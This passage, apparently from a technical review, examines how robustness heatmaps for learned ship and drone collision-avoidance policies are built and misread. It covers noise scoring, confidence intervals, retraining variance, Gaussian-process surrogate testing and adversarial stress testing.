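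Comparing these figures with the 12.7-metre limits gives a one-axis robustness heatmap, and each row of the table below is one such map. The columns from 30 m² onwards lie outside the training envelope. Colouring the map for variances that fall between the columns would require a further assumption.

| Margin in metres at noise variance (m²) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
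| A: obstacle margin | 27.7 | 25.6 | 30.2 | 37.5 | 40.9 | 45.4 | 51.6 |
| B: obstacle margin | 19.1 | 11.0 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 1.8 | −1.3 | – |
| A: lower of obstacle and path margins | 12.6 | 12.5 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 8.1 | −1.9 |
| B: lower of obstacle and path margins | 12.0 | 11.0 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 1.8 | −1.3 | – |

Policy A's obstacle margin mostly grows with the noise because A steers farther from the obstacle when its input indicates noisier readings. Lee and colleagues describe this as putting safety before efficiency. The top row alone would give the misleading impression that fog makes the ship safer. The third row also counts the path requirement, and A eventually fails there because it starts to wander before it has detected anything.

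Lee and colleagues report that A met both limits up to a variance of 58 m², 132 percent above the highest training value, and that B failed at 44 m², 76 percent above it. Variance is the square of the typical error, so the increases are smaller in metres. The typical error was at most 5 metres in training, compared with 7.6 metres at the highest variance where A met the limits and 6.6 metres where B failed, increases of 52 and 33 percent. A map with standard deviation on its axis would show a much smaller extension beyond the training range.

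The two limits also come from different failures. A drifted off its path, while B appeared to come too close to the obstacle. Lee and colleagues call 12.7 metres a strict limit for path-following because ships normally allow a few nautical miles. With a limit of 20 metres, A would have passed at 60 m² as well.

Scoring by total reward would have reversed the policies' order, because B earned more reward than A even though it passed closer to the obstacle. B earned 771 to A's 708 without noise, and 771 to A's 696 at 25 m².

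### Did policy B really come closer?

The table gives one value for each policy at each noise level, with no measure of spread. Lee and colleagues used a single obstacle position, in the middle of the path, and the same random seeds for the manoeuvres they describe in detail, so the simulator generated the same sequence of random errors each time. The margins appear to come from the same setup. If so, each column comes from a single run, and another seed or obstacle position could move the point of failure.

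B's smallest distance from the obstacle is more seriously in doubt. It falls from 31.8 metres without noise to 11.4 metres at 50 m², but Lee and colleagues also report that B's manoeuvre past the same obstacle hardly changed, so the distance should have hardly changed too. At the closest point, the rudder command was 9.70 degrees without noise and 9.71 degrees at 25 m².

Dividing the fall at each noise level by the standard deviation of the noise gives a nearly constant ratio of 2.6, 2.7, 2.7, 2.7 and 2.9. A possible explanation is that the ship passed at about 32 metres every time and one lidar reading near the closest point was about 2.7 standard deviations too short. Repeating the random seed would reproduce that error at every noise level, scaled in proportion to the noise.

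This explanation fits the paper's definitions, which use the same symbol for the smallest distance and the noisy lidar measurement. Lee and colleagues also write that, for the same manoeuvres, more noise makes an episode more likely to meet the collision criterion. That makes sense only if the criterion depends on the noisy readings, since the true distances would be the same.

B's failure at 44 m² may therefore have been a false alarm, with around 32 metres still between the lidar and the obstacle. Recomputing the score from the true positions, which any simulator has, would show whether it was. Rescoring would probably preserve A's advantage, because short readings would make A's distances look too small as well, and its rudder movements did grow with the noise, but it would remove the evidence that B becomes unsafe. Pham and colleagues avoid this problem by adding noise only to what the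 policy and safety layer observe and always scoring collisions on the true positions.

### A half-beam limit on a long ship

The lidar stands in the middle of the ship, so a reading of 12.7 metres directly to the side means the obstacle is touching the hull. A reading of 13 metres there passes the test, although the gap is only 30 centimetres. Even policy A's 40 metres without noise is about 0.02 nautical miles, far closer than any navigator would choose to pass. Lee and colleagues were studying last-moment avoidance, where margins are small, but a map for operators would need a larger limit. At 0.1 nautical miles, or 185 metres, every cell in both policies' rows would be red.

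In other directions the limit is too low even to detect contact. If the hull were a rectangle, its edge would lie at a distance

$$h(\theta) = \min\left(\frac{87.5}{\cos\theta},\ \frac{12.7}{\sin\theta}\right)$$

metres from the lidar, where $\theta$ is the angle from the bow. Directly ahead this is 87.5 metres, and 10 degrees off the bow it is about 73 metres. An obstacle at 50 metres in that direction would already be inside the hull, yet the score would record a margin of 37 metres. The tables don't give the direction of the closest reading. It was probably well to the side, since the ship was passing the obstacle, and then the reported margins are close to the real clearance.

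The score also has a gap at the stern, which swings towards an obstacle when the ship turns away from it. The lidar covers 112.5 degrees on each side of the bow, so most of the rear half of the ship is outside its view. A safer score would subtract the distance to the hull's edge from the true distance to obstacles in every direction and take the lowest result over the whole run.

### Actual noise and stated noise

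Policy A can react to noise through the actual variance of the lidar readings and through the stated variance it receives as an input. Lee and colleagues separated these effects by setting the two variances independently. Starting from a run without noise, they raised only the actual variance to 25 m², and the rudder commands changed with a standard deviation of 0.48 degrees. When they instead raised only the stated variance to 25 m², the standard deviation was 1.53 degrees. When they started with both at 25 m², setting the actual variance to zero changed the commands by 0.36 degrees, and setting the stated variance to zero changed them by 1.61 degrees.

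The stated noise level therefore matters about three to four times as much as the noise itself. Lee and colleagues conclude that a real ship would need an accurate estimate of its sensor noise, as well as good filtering. If fog scattered the laser pulses and the software did not detect this, A would steer much as it does in clear air, without the extra distance that makes it look robust.

The noise axis should therefore be two axes, one for the actual variance and one for the stated variance. The two are equal in all seven columns of A's map. The dangerous combination is high actual noise with a low stated variance. For that combination, the study reports how the rudder commands and the critic's estimates changed, but not how close the ship came to the obstacle.

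### The display that the review describes

The later version of the review, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025), describes the container-ship study as having a live display that let operators assess safety margins at the current noise level.

The study included no such display and no operators. Its method section describes the simulation, the training and the two robustness measurements but no interface, and its conclusions don't propose one. The only plots with a colour scale are density maps that compare the reward the critic predicted with the reward the policy then received. Their colours show how often each pair of values occurred, not where the ship was safe.

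The review's summary table also fits this reading. It lists the study under collision avoidance, decision making, safety and robustness, whereas it lists several other studies under human-machine interfaces.

A live version would also need software, which the study did not build, to estimate the current noise and look up the stored margin for that level. The smallest distance can't be used as a warning during the approach because it is known only after the ship has passed the obstacle. The existing margins cover one ship, one kind of obstacle and one kind of noise. They are a start on the lookup table, but far from enough for a navigation chart overlay.

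### Later tests of ship policies

The noise experiment by Pham and colleagues is much larger and uses thousands of recorded passages for each condition instead of a single obstacle. They gave each neighbouring ship's observed position a new random error every 10 seconds. The table below shows the share of passages that ended in a collision.

| Condition | Policy alone | Policy with safety layer |
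|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 19.7% | 1.1% |
| Noise, standard deviation 10 m | 19.4% | 18.2% |
| Noise, standard deviation 25 m | 19.4% | 26.1% |
| Noise, standard deviation 50 m | 19.6% | 28.6% |
| Observations 30 seconds old | 19.7% | 2.0% |

The safety layer prevents nearly all collisions when positions are accurate, but with 25 metres of noise it causes more than it prevents. Noise has this effect because the layer estimates each neighbour's velocity from two positions 10 seconds apart and extends that velocity over 160 seconds. With an error of 10 metres in each position, the velocity is typically off by $\sqrt{2} \times 10 / 10 \approx 1.4$ metres per second in each direction, and the forecast position by about 226 metres. A 30-second delay does far less harm, since most ships in an anchorage hardly move in that time. Smoothing the positions before estimating velocity should reduce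 the error, so the same policy and safety layer could have quite different maps with different tracking software.

A stable score isn't enough to make a policy robust. In the column for the policy alone, noise makes almost no difference to the score, but the policy collides in about one passage in five, so its map would be red throughout.

A similar caution applies to *Towards End to End Motion Planning and Execution for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026), which concludes that a learned policy for an underwater vehicle is robust because sensor noise left its success rate unchanged. The success rate can stay constant even if the vehicle passes closer to obstacles, as long as it doesn't hit them. The smallest distances between the vehicle and obstacles would show whether noise had reduced the safety margin.

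Variance also can't describe every kind of noise. *Perturbation-mitigated USV Navigation with Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a policy for uncrewed surface vessels with four kinds: the normally distributed errors that Lee and colleagues used, Poisson noise, sudden jumps to extreme values, and blocked readings that imitate a partial sensor failure. A blocked lidar beam may miss an obstacle entirely, while an ordinary error of a few metres only shifts its apparent position. Each kind of noise would need its own axis or chart.

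Field tests are rarer. In *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control*, Batista, Aravecchia and colleagues (2025) tested a learned policy on a real vessel, which they disturbed with uneven drag and an off-centre load. They report that the policy performed reliably, and they measured how much its performance fell in simulation and on the water. The task was to collect floating waste, so the result is stronger evidence that the policy can control the vessel than that it can avoid collisions.

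Changes to a ship can affect a policy's performance as much as changes in its surroundings. Lesy, Anwar and Mercelis (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Autonomous Shipping*, trained two policies to steer a 175,000-kilogram ship through simulated ports. They then changed the ship's mass and turn rate without retraining the policies, as if the ship had taken on cargo or the policy had been moved to another vessel.

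One policy was trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards some randomness in the actions during training, and the other with MuZero, which learns a model of how the ship moves and uses it to plan. MuZero's performance fell quickly as the ship's mass rose, while SAC's held up for longer. MuZero did better with lighter ships. SAC still performed decently at ten times the normal turn rate, but its performance dropped sooner when the ship turned more slowly than in training, perhaps because the ship could no longer turn sharply when needed.

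The score in these tests is the mean total reward, which combines reaching the goal with avoiding collisions. A lower score could result from more collisions or fewer completed trips, and an operator would respond differently to each. Lesy and colleagues also changed mass and turn rate separately, just as Pham and colleagues applied the current, the noise and the delay one at a time. On a map of mass against turn rate, such tests fill one row and one column, so nobody has tested the cell for a heavily loaded ship that also turns slowly.

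## Running enough tests to trust a cell

A cell's score is an estimate from a limited number of simulated encounters, so it depends partly on luck. On a map coloured by success rate, 10 successes out of 10 look the same as 1,000 out of 1,000, though the longer record is far better evidence. Testers who want to show the difference can fill the map in six steps:

1. They divide the two axes into intervals. Twenty intervals of wind speed and twenty of target speed make 400 cells.
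2. For each run, they draw a wind speed and a target speed at random within the cell, and draw the remaining conditions from a distribution that they publish with the map.
3. They run the policy $n$ times in the cell, with new random values each time.
4. They count the failures $k$, using a definition of failure that they fixed beforehand.
5. They compute an interval around the failure rate $k/n$.
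6. They colour the cell by the rate, the interval or both.

If the runs are independent and each fails with probability $p$, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\,p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Here $p$ is the policy's true failure rate, averaged over the conditions that the testers draw from. A good way to estimate it is the interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. With $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence, it runs between

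$$\frac{1}{1 + z^2/n}\left(\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right).$$

Three failures in 100 runs give a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.0 to 8.5 percent for the failure rate. If testers repeated the set of 100 runs many times, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true rate. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, does not work when there are no failures, because it gives an interval of zero width.

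For a cell without failures there is also an exact upper bound. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for $p$ gives

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is close to $3/n$ unless $n$ is small. Ten runs without a failure leave room for a failure rate of 26 percent. Getting the bound below 1 percent takes 299 runs without a failure, and getting it below 0.1 percent takes 2,995.

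### A hundred successes in a hundred encounters

In *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021), Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues trained a policy on a simulated scale model of a supply ship. They penalised it according to a collision-risk index that combines CPA and TCPA with the target ship's distance, its bearing and how directly it is approaching. They then tested the policy against one other ship in head-on encounters, crossings from starboard and crossings from port. The policy behaved correctly in all 100 episodes of each type.

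If a policy passes all 100 tests of one type of encounter, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate for that type is $1 - 0.05^{1/100}$, or about 3 percent. A policy that fails one encounter in 34 would still pass 100 in a row about 5 percent of the time. For 95 percent confidence that the bounds for all three types hold at once, each bound has to rise to 4 percent.

These bounds apply only to encounters drawn in the same way as the tests. Larsen and colleagues varied the target ship's starting angle and course by no more than 5 degrees either way, used only large target ships and assumed a calm sea. If a map divides the bearing into 20 intervals, each is 18 degrees wide, so the head-on tests would not cover a whole cell. They did not run this test for overtaking. They also tried the policy in simulated Norwegian waters with recorded traffic, but they show example tracks and give no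 success counts for those trials, so no bound can be computed. They caution that success in isolated encounters doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in more complex ones.

### Four hundred cells at once

When a map has many cells, some will look good or bad by chance. Suppose a policy fails in 10 percent of encounters in every cell of a 400-cell map, so an accurate map would have a single colour. If testers run 10 encounters per cell, the chance of seeing no failures in a given cell is $0.9^{10} = 0.349$, so about 139 cells will appear to be free of failures.

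If cells with no failures are green, cells with one or two are yellow, and the rest are red, the map will have about 139 green cells, 233 yellow and 28 red. The worst cell will almost certainly show a failure rate of at least 40 percent. In about 92 of the 760 pairs of adjacent cells in a 20 by 20 grid, both cells will be green, so the map will seem to have safe regions. An operator would take over needlessly in the red cells and trust the policy too much in the green ones. Engineers might spend weeks looking for the cause of a pattern that would change if the tests were rerun with new random numbers.

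The most direct remedy is more runs.

| Runs per cell | Runs for 400 cells | Expected cells with no failure, if the true rate is 10% | Upper bound for a cell with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,000 | 139 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 12,000 | 17 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 23,600 | 0.8 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 40,000 | 0.01 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 120,000 | 0 | 1.0% |

With 100 runs per cell, an unreliable cell almost never gets a perfect record by chance, but the estimated failure rates are still rough. Ten failures give an interval from 5.5 to 17.4 percent. Halving that width takes about 400 runs per cell, or 160,000 for the whole map.

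The time needed for 40,000 runs depends on the simulator. At one second each, they take 11 hours on one processor. Pham and colleagues built a simulator of the Singapore Strait that advances in 10-second steps and can run a learned policy at 22,400 steps per second on a consumer graphics card. A half-hour encounter takes 180 steps, so the whole map would take about five minutes.

A detailed simulation is much slower. Deowan and Kelasidi (2026), in *Unified Planning–Learning Framework for Robust UUV Navigation Under Partial Observability*, simulated an underwater vehicle with sonar and a depth camera, and each 20-millisecond step took 28.6 milliseconds to compute. At that speed, 40,000 half-hour encounters would take one workstation more than three years. The runs are independent, so a hundred workstations could finish them in 12 days.

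Pooling neighbouring cells takes less testing. Merging the 400 cells into 100 blocks of four gives each block 40 of the original runs, and only one or two blocks would then show no failures. However, if the policy fails 40 percent of the time in one cell and never in the other three, the block's failure rate is 10 percent, which looks harmless. Testers should at least avoid pooling cells in which the COLREGs impose different duties.

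Epidemiologists face the same trade-off when they map disease rates by county. The 2020 review *Causes of Misleading Statistics and Research Results Irreproducibility* warns that such maps can be highly deceptive where samples are small, and that adjusting the estimates can create patterns that don't exist. *Reliable event rates for disease mapping* (2023) compares two models that use information from neighbouring counties to estimate rates of preterm birth. With the standard model, almost every county's estimate counted as reliable and the map was very smooth, because few counties had enough preterm births to outweigh the influence of their neighbours. Restricting this influence produced more extreme rates, and several counties' estimates no longer counted as reliable. Similar models can share information between the cells of a robustness heatmap.

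Another option is to colour each cell by the upper bound on its failure rate instead of the rate itself. If green means that the bound is below 5 percent, no cell with 10 runs can be green, and a cell with 100 runs is green if it has at most one failure. With 100 runs per cell, only about one map in eight would contain a false green cell for the policy that fails 10 percent of the time. However, good cells would often not be green. For a policy with a true failure rate of 2 percent, only 40 percent of cells would be green at 100 runs each, but over 90 percent would be at 400 runs each. Testers also have to fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until a cell turns green makes a false green more likely.

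Leaving cells with few runs blank lets the operator see where there is too little evidence. This matters most for maps built from recorded traffic, where some cells may contain only a few encounters. Under the 5 percent rule, a cell with fewer than 59 runs can't be green, so it should usually be blank, but it can still be red if enough runs fail. For example, five failures in ten runs give an interval for the failure rate that starts at 24 percent, which is bad enough to act on.

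### Recent maps of learned navigation

Published maps from 2026 mostly have between 10 and 200 runs per cell. One map with confidence intervals comes from Sona Preethy Wilson's 2026 master's thesis at the University of Vaasa in Finland, *Analysis and Improvement of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mobile Robot Navigation*. Wilson trained a simulated ball-shaped robot to cross a square arena with fixed and moving obstacles. Training for the tested policy went up to a 50-metre arena with three fixed obstacles and four moving ones at 1.2 metres per second. The thesis charts the policy's success in 11 configurations not used in training, six of which are below.

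| Configuration | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seven moving obstacles | 97.5% | 94.3–98.9% |
| Obstacles at 2.0 m/s | 99.0% | 96.4–99.7% |
| Obstacles moving in circles | 97.0% | 93.6–98.6% |
| Six fixed and eight moving obstacles, at 2.0 m/s | 93.5% | 89.2–96.2% |
| 70-metre arena | 87.0% | 81.6–91.0% |
| 15-metre arena, with fewer and slower obstacles | 52.0% | 45.1–58.8% |

The thesis reports 100 episodes per configuration, but its 97.5 percent figure would then require 97.5 episodes, and its intervals match 200 episodes. Its heatmap groups the named configurations by what changed, so most combinations have no cell.

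The interval for the small arena is far below all the others, so the failure there is real. Wilson attributes it to the robot starting close to the walls with behavior suited to a larger space. The data don't show that extra obstacles helped, although the thesis calls the 97.5 percent with seven moving obstacles a statistically reliable improvement on the 96 percent in training conditions. The interval for the 97.5 percent result includes 96 percent, and the training figure is itself uncertain.

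A further test varied one condition at a time over 24 settings, with 50 episodes per setting. The summary marks a "cliff point" at an obstacle speed of 2.2 metres per second, where success fell from 98 to 96 percent. That is one extra failure in 50 episodes, and success was back at 98 percent at 3.0 metres per second. By contrast, the drops to 18 percent in a 10-metre arena and 36 percent in a 100-metre one are too large to be due to chance.

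*OmniRisk* (2026) provides a two-axis map for a drone that dodges moving obstacles, with 50 simulated flights per cell. It uses different random seeds for these flights than for training, and tests rival methods on the same encounters.

| Obstacles | 2 m/s | 6 m/s | 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 4 | 98% | 94% | 88% |
| 6 | 96% | 90% | 84% |

The interval for the worst cell runs from 71.5 to 91.7 percent, so that cell may not really be worse than its neighbour at 88 percent. But the success rate falls along every row and column, which is much better evidence of a trend than any single pair of cells.

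The map by Deowan and Kelasidi is larger, with 90 cells covering every combination of three fixed-obstacle counts, five moving-obstacle counts and six obstacle speeds. In the 40 milder cells, the average collision rate was 1.1 percent, and 38 of them had no collisions. The other two must have averaged about 22 percent, which can't be seen from the overall average alone. Average success in the 40 cells was 82.8 percent, so about 16 percent of runs neither reached the goal nor collided.

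Deowan and Kelasidi don't give the number of runs per cell. If it was 25, the number they report for each method in their main comparison, a cell with no recorded collisions could still have a true collision rate of up to 11 percent. Even the figure of 25 is uncertain, because the comparison gives their best policy a success rate of 87 percent, which is impossible with 25 episodes. Eighteen cells provide a check on the map's noise. They have no moving obstacles, so the speed setting makes no difference, and results within each group of six should differ only by chance.

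With fewer runs, the map becomes jagged. *ClearNav* (2026) tested drone policies in crossing traffic with 24 episodes per setting. As the traffic got faster, one policy's success rates were 95.8, 54.2, 58.3, 70.8 and 33.3 percent. The overall fall is clear, but the rise from 58.3 to 70.8 percent represents only three more successful episodes. The obstacle field was also the same at every speed, and a different field could produce a different curve.

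Real flights are even scarcer. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 10 flights for each combination of clutter and target speed. All 10 succeeded at each of three speeds in the two easier environments, but each of those six cells could still have a failure rate as high as 26 percent. Together, the 60 flights give an upper bound of 4.9 percent on the average failure rate across the six cells, but they used networks trained separately for different target speeds, so that average does not describe any single policy.

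The binomial formulas also assume that runs are independent, which may not hold when several runs share a simulated world. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports that a safety program raised a drone's success in dense obstacles from 4 to 28 of 60 missions. The Wilson interval for 28 of 60 is 35 to 59 percent. However, the missions took place in only 12 simulated worlds, five in each. If missions in the same world tend to succeed or fail together, they provide less evidence than independent missions would. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, 60 missions provide about as much evidence as $60/(1 + 4 \times 0.5) = 20$ independent ones, and the interval widens to 27 to 67 percent. It is better to generate a new world for every run.

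Test results can also overstate a system's reliability if developers used the same tests to improve it. The *Aero-VPA* researchers revised their safety program using one mission from each world and held out the other four. Pham and colleagues used test results to choose which saved version of each network to report. When they instead chose using a separate month of traffic, the share of ships reaching their destinations was only 0.19 percentage points lower on average, so the bias was small in that case.

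### One map for each set of weights

Running more encounters makes the estimate for one trained network more precise, but another network from the same training process may behave differently. Training starts from random weights and uses random experience, so repeating it with a new seed produces a different policy. If $p_j$ is the failure rate of the $j$-th trained network in a cell, the variance of the measured rate across networks is

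$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \operatorname{Var}(p_j) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[p_j(1-p_j)\right]}{n}.$$

More test runs reduce the error from chance in the tests, but not the variation between separately trained versions of a policy. Pham and colleagues trained a policy three times with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested each version on 7,600 recorded passages. On average, 33.8 percent of ships reached their destinations, with a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across the three versions. Those figures are possible only if one version succeeded in about 88 percent of passages and the other two averaged about 7 percent. Chance in the test passages would produce a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point. Most of their other methods varied by less than one point between trainings, so the amount of variation depends heavily on the algorithm.

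Researchers judging a training method should treat each trained network as one data point. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a study of obstacle avoidance, computes its confidence intervals across training seeds for this reason. But an operator needs the result for the network steering the ship. A map averaged over Pham and colleagues' three PPO versions would show about 34 percent success, which is wrong for all three.

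Further training can change a policy just as much. In the Vaasa thesis, Wilson trained the policy for another 10,000 steps among 11 obstacles at 1.6 metres per second, a configuration in which it had succeeded 97.5 percent of the time. Success dropped to 86.5 percent, and collisions rose from 2.5 to 13.5 percent. The same amount of extra training with seven moving obstacles at the original speed left success unchanged, and nobody could have predicted from the old map which configuration would get worse.

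Developers should therefore label each map with the exact version of the network and withdraw it after any retraining, even one meant as an improvement, until they have rerun the tests on the new version. Reusing the same random encounters lets them find those that the old network handled and the new one does not. They can do this after every update if the simulator fills the map in five minutes, but if it takes three years of computing time, they will be strongly tempted to keep using the old map.

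## Estimating the conditions between the tests

When one simulation takes minutes of computing, testers can't afford hundreds of runs in every cell. They can instead simulate a limited number of conditions and estimate the scores in between with a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model fitted to the results. The procedure is a loop:

1. Testers simulate a few conditions spread across the map and score each run.
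2. They fit the surrogate to the scores.
3. The surrogate supplies an estimated score and an uncertainty for every other condition.
4. A selection rule uses both to pick the next condition to simulate.
5. Testers add the new score to the data and return to step 2, until the results satisfy a stopping rule.

### Gaussian processes

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown scores as normally distributed quantities that are strongly correlated when the conditions are similar. A function called the kernel sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. A common choice is

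$$k(c, c') = a^2 \exp\left(-\frac{|c - c'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $a$ is the typical size of the variation in scores across the map, and the length scale $\ell$ is roughly how far the conditions can change before the old score becomes a poor guide.

Suppose testers have simulated conditions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and obtained the scores $y$. The prediction for a new condition $c$ is then a normal distribution with mean and variance

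$$\mu(c) = m + \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}(y - m), \qquad \sigma^2(c) = a^2 - \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

Here $K$ holds the kernel values between every pair of tested conditions, and $\mathbf{k}$ holds those between $c$ and each tested condition. The constant $m$ is the score that testers expect before any tests, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance in score between repeated runs in the same conditions. The estimate $\mu(c)$ combines the known scores and gives most weight to nearby tests. The uncertainty $\sigma(c)$ is small near a test and rises towards $a$ as $c$ moves away from all the tests.

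### A check on the container-ship figures

The container-ship experiment by Lee and colleagues, which measured how much lidar noise two policies could tolerate, offers a small test of such estimates. They gave Policy B's smallest distance to the obstacle at noise variances of 40 and 50 m², and they also reported the variance at which it first broke the 12.7-metre limit. Drawing a straight line between the two distances, 14.53 and 11.44 metres, puts the first violation at

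$$40 + 10 \times \frac{14.53 - 12.7}{14.53 - 11.44} \approx 46.$$

Lee and colleagues reported 44. The same method works better for Policy A, which failed by straying from its path. Its path error rose from 4.57 metres at a variance of 50 to 14.63 metres at 60, so the line crosses the limit at about 58, as reported.

An error of two units is small, but it is on the unsafe side. At a variance of 45, the line gives Policy B a margin of 0.3 metres, so an interpolated map would be green where the policy had already failed. If B reached the limit at exactly 44, its distance fell by 1.8 metres over the first four units and by only 1.3 metres over the next six. A straight line cannot represent that change in slope or show that there might be one.

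A Gaussian process can give a warning if its settings are right. The table below uses only B's margins at 40 and 50 m², which are 1.83 and −1.26 metres. The settings, invented for illustration, are $m = 0$, $a = 5$ metres and no variation between repeated runs. With a length scale of 10 m², for example, the kernel value is 22.06 between a variance of 45 m² and each test, and 15.16 between the two tests. Each margin therefore gets a weight of $22.06/(25 + 15.16) = 0.549$, and the estimated margin at 45 m² is $0.549 \times (1.83 - 1.26) = 0.31$ metres.

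| Noise variance (m²) | Margin and 95% range, length scale 10 | Margin and 95% range, length scale 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0.7 m (−1.0 to 2.3) | 0.6 m (0.4 to 0.8) |
| 45 | 0.3 m (−1.4 to 2.0) | 0.3 m (0.1 to 0.5) |
| 80 | 0.0 m (−9.8 to 9.8) | −5.4 m (−11.5 to 0.6) |

Both versions give nearly the same estimates at 44 and 45, all slightly too high. With the shorter length scale, the range at 44 includes failure, so a cautious map would leave that stretch uncoloured. With the longer one, the model predicts an almost certain pass at 44, where the policy failed.

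Two tests are too few to show which length scale is right. Software normally picks the value that makes the observed scores most probable, but with so few tests this is still largely a guess. Using a single length scale also assumes that scores change equally smoothly across the whole map. This may not hold at sea, because the own ship's duty can change abruptly at a bearing of 112.5 degrees. Testers should therefore fit each side of that line separately.

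### Choosing the next test and deciding when to stop

A simple selection rule is to simulate the condition with the lowest plausible score,

$$c_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_c \left[\mu(c) - \lambda\,\sigma(c)\right],$$

where a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to uncertainty. With $\lambda = 2$ and the shorter length scale, the value is −1.4 metres at a variance of 45 and about −10 at 80. The next simulation would therefore be at 80, where there is no evidence yet. Once the tests have covered the range, the uncertainties become more even and the rule increasingly favours conditions where the estimate itself is low.

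*Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to the collision-avoidance system of a small high-speed vessel. It states requirements for safe distance, completing the mission and following the COLREGs in signal temporal logic, and scores each run by its robustness value. The test program runs new simulations where the estimated robustness is low or the uncertainty is high. It stops when it has covered the whole range of conditions to a chosen level of confidence, or when a run breaks the requirement.

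Torben and colleagues report that the method finished in a feasible time and found failures that would be hard to find by hand or by brute force. When it finds none, they call the result verification, but it is a statistical statement that depends on the kernel, as the example with two length scales shows. The confidence level also applies to one condition at a time. If each of 400 cells has just reached 95 percent confidence, about 20 can be expected to be unsafe. Stopping at the first failure suits a developer who wants to fix it, but making a map requires further tests to find how far the failures extend.

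A score of 1 for failure and 0 for success needs a different treatment, because a normal distribution could predict a failure probability below zero. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) pass the prediction through an S-shaped curve that keeps it between 0 and 1. Each round of their method runs three tests: one where the surrogate is most uncertain, one on the predicted edge of a failure region, and one inside such a region. All three choices favour conditions that are common in operation, although this preference fades for the first two as testing goes on.

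The method was tested on a neural network that detects runways in camera images, developed for an autonomous cargo aircraft. A flight simulator rendered the runway from glide slopes of 1 to 7 degrees and distances of 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, and an image counted as a failure if the network missed the runway. After 999 images, the surrogate predicted success or failure at 250,000 points on a grid of these two conditions. The result is effectively a robustness heatmap, and it showed several separate failure regions.

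Nobody knows the true map for the runway network, so Moss and colleagues also used two artificial problems with known failure regions, one shaped like the runway network's and the other made up of two separate squares. They compared their selection rules with simpler ways of placing 999 tests, fitting the same kind of surrogate each time. The table shows the share of the map that the surrogate classified correctly and the error in the overall failure probability, as a percentage of the true value.

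| Placement of tests | Runway-like: map correct | Runway-like: probability error | Squares: map correct | Squares: probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 99.2% | 26% | 99.1% | 17% |
| Sobol sequence | 99.1% | 51% | 99.4% | 27% |
| Regular grid | 99.3% | 58% | 98.9% | 26% |
| Bayesian safety validation | 99.98% | 0.7% | 100% | 0.7% |

A map built on a regular grid was more than 99 percent correct, but its estimate of the failure probability was still off by over half. Misclassified points matter more in common conditions, where a strip barely visible on the map can contain most of the failures that would happen in operation. A mapmaker with a limited number of tests should therefore run more of them in the traffic and weather the ship will usually meet, even if this leaves the corners of the map less certain.

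### Searching for failures

Falsification searches for any conditions that make the system violate a requirement, which is a narrower aim than mapping the score everywhere. The search program typically tries to minimise the robustness value, so when the limit is 200 metres, a pass at 210 metres counts as progress over one at 900 metres. A score that recorded only collisions would be the same for both passes, so it could not guide the search.

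In a related method called adaptive stress testing, an adversary trained by reinforcement learning disturbs the system and earns more reward for failures that are likely to occur. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, built such an adversary for ships. The ship under test uses a simple rule-based program, not a learned policy. When a collision threatens, the program goes to half throttle and turns a fixed angle to starboard. It can respond to only one target ship at a time, and the adversary controls two. The adversary can add up to five waypoints to each target ship's route, with turns limited to 30 degrees, and large or abrupt changes of direction reduce its reward.

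The adversary trained on 100 traffic situations from DNV's traffic generator and caused a collision in 68 of them. Across five training runs, the number ranged from 64 to 69, with a mean of 66.8. The runs took more than five days on average, using 64 processor cores.

Sitorus and colleagues then changed the own ship's program so that it turned to port, and the trained adversary caused only 19 collisions. The adversary had learned to exploit turns to starboard, so this low count did not show that the new program was safer. After further training against both versions, the adversary caused collisions in 55 percent of situations. Comparing the two programs using the original adversary would have greatly overstated the advantage of turning to port.

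The same problem affects single situations. In one, the adversary found no collision, but a second adversary, trained with the SAC algorithm, caused one by sending a slower target ship across the own ship's route at a much larger angle. In two other situations, the target ships were too slow or too badly placed to reach the own ship. If a search finds no failure in a cell, the system may be safe there, a failure may be physically impossible, or the search may have missed one. The map should not show all three cases in the same green.

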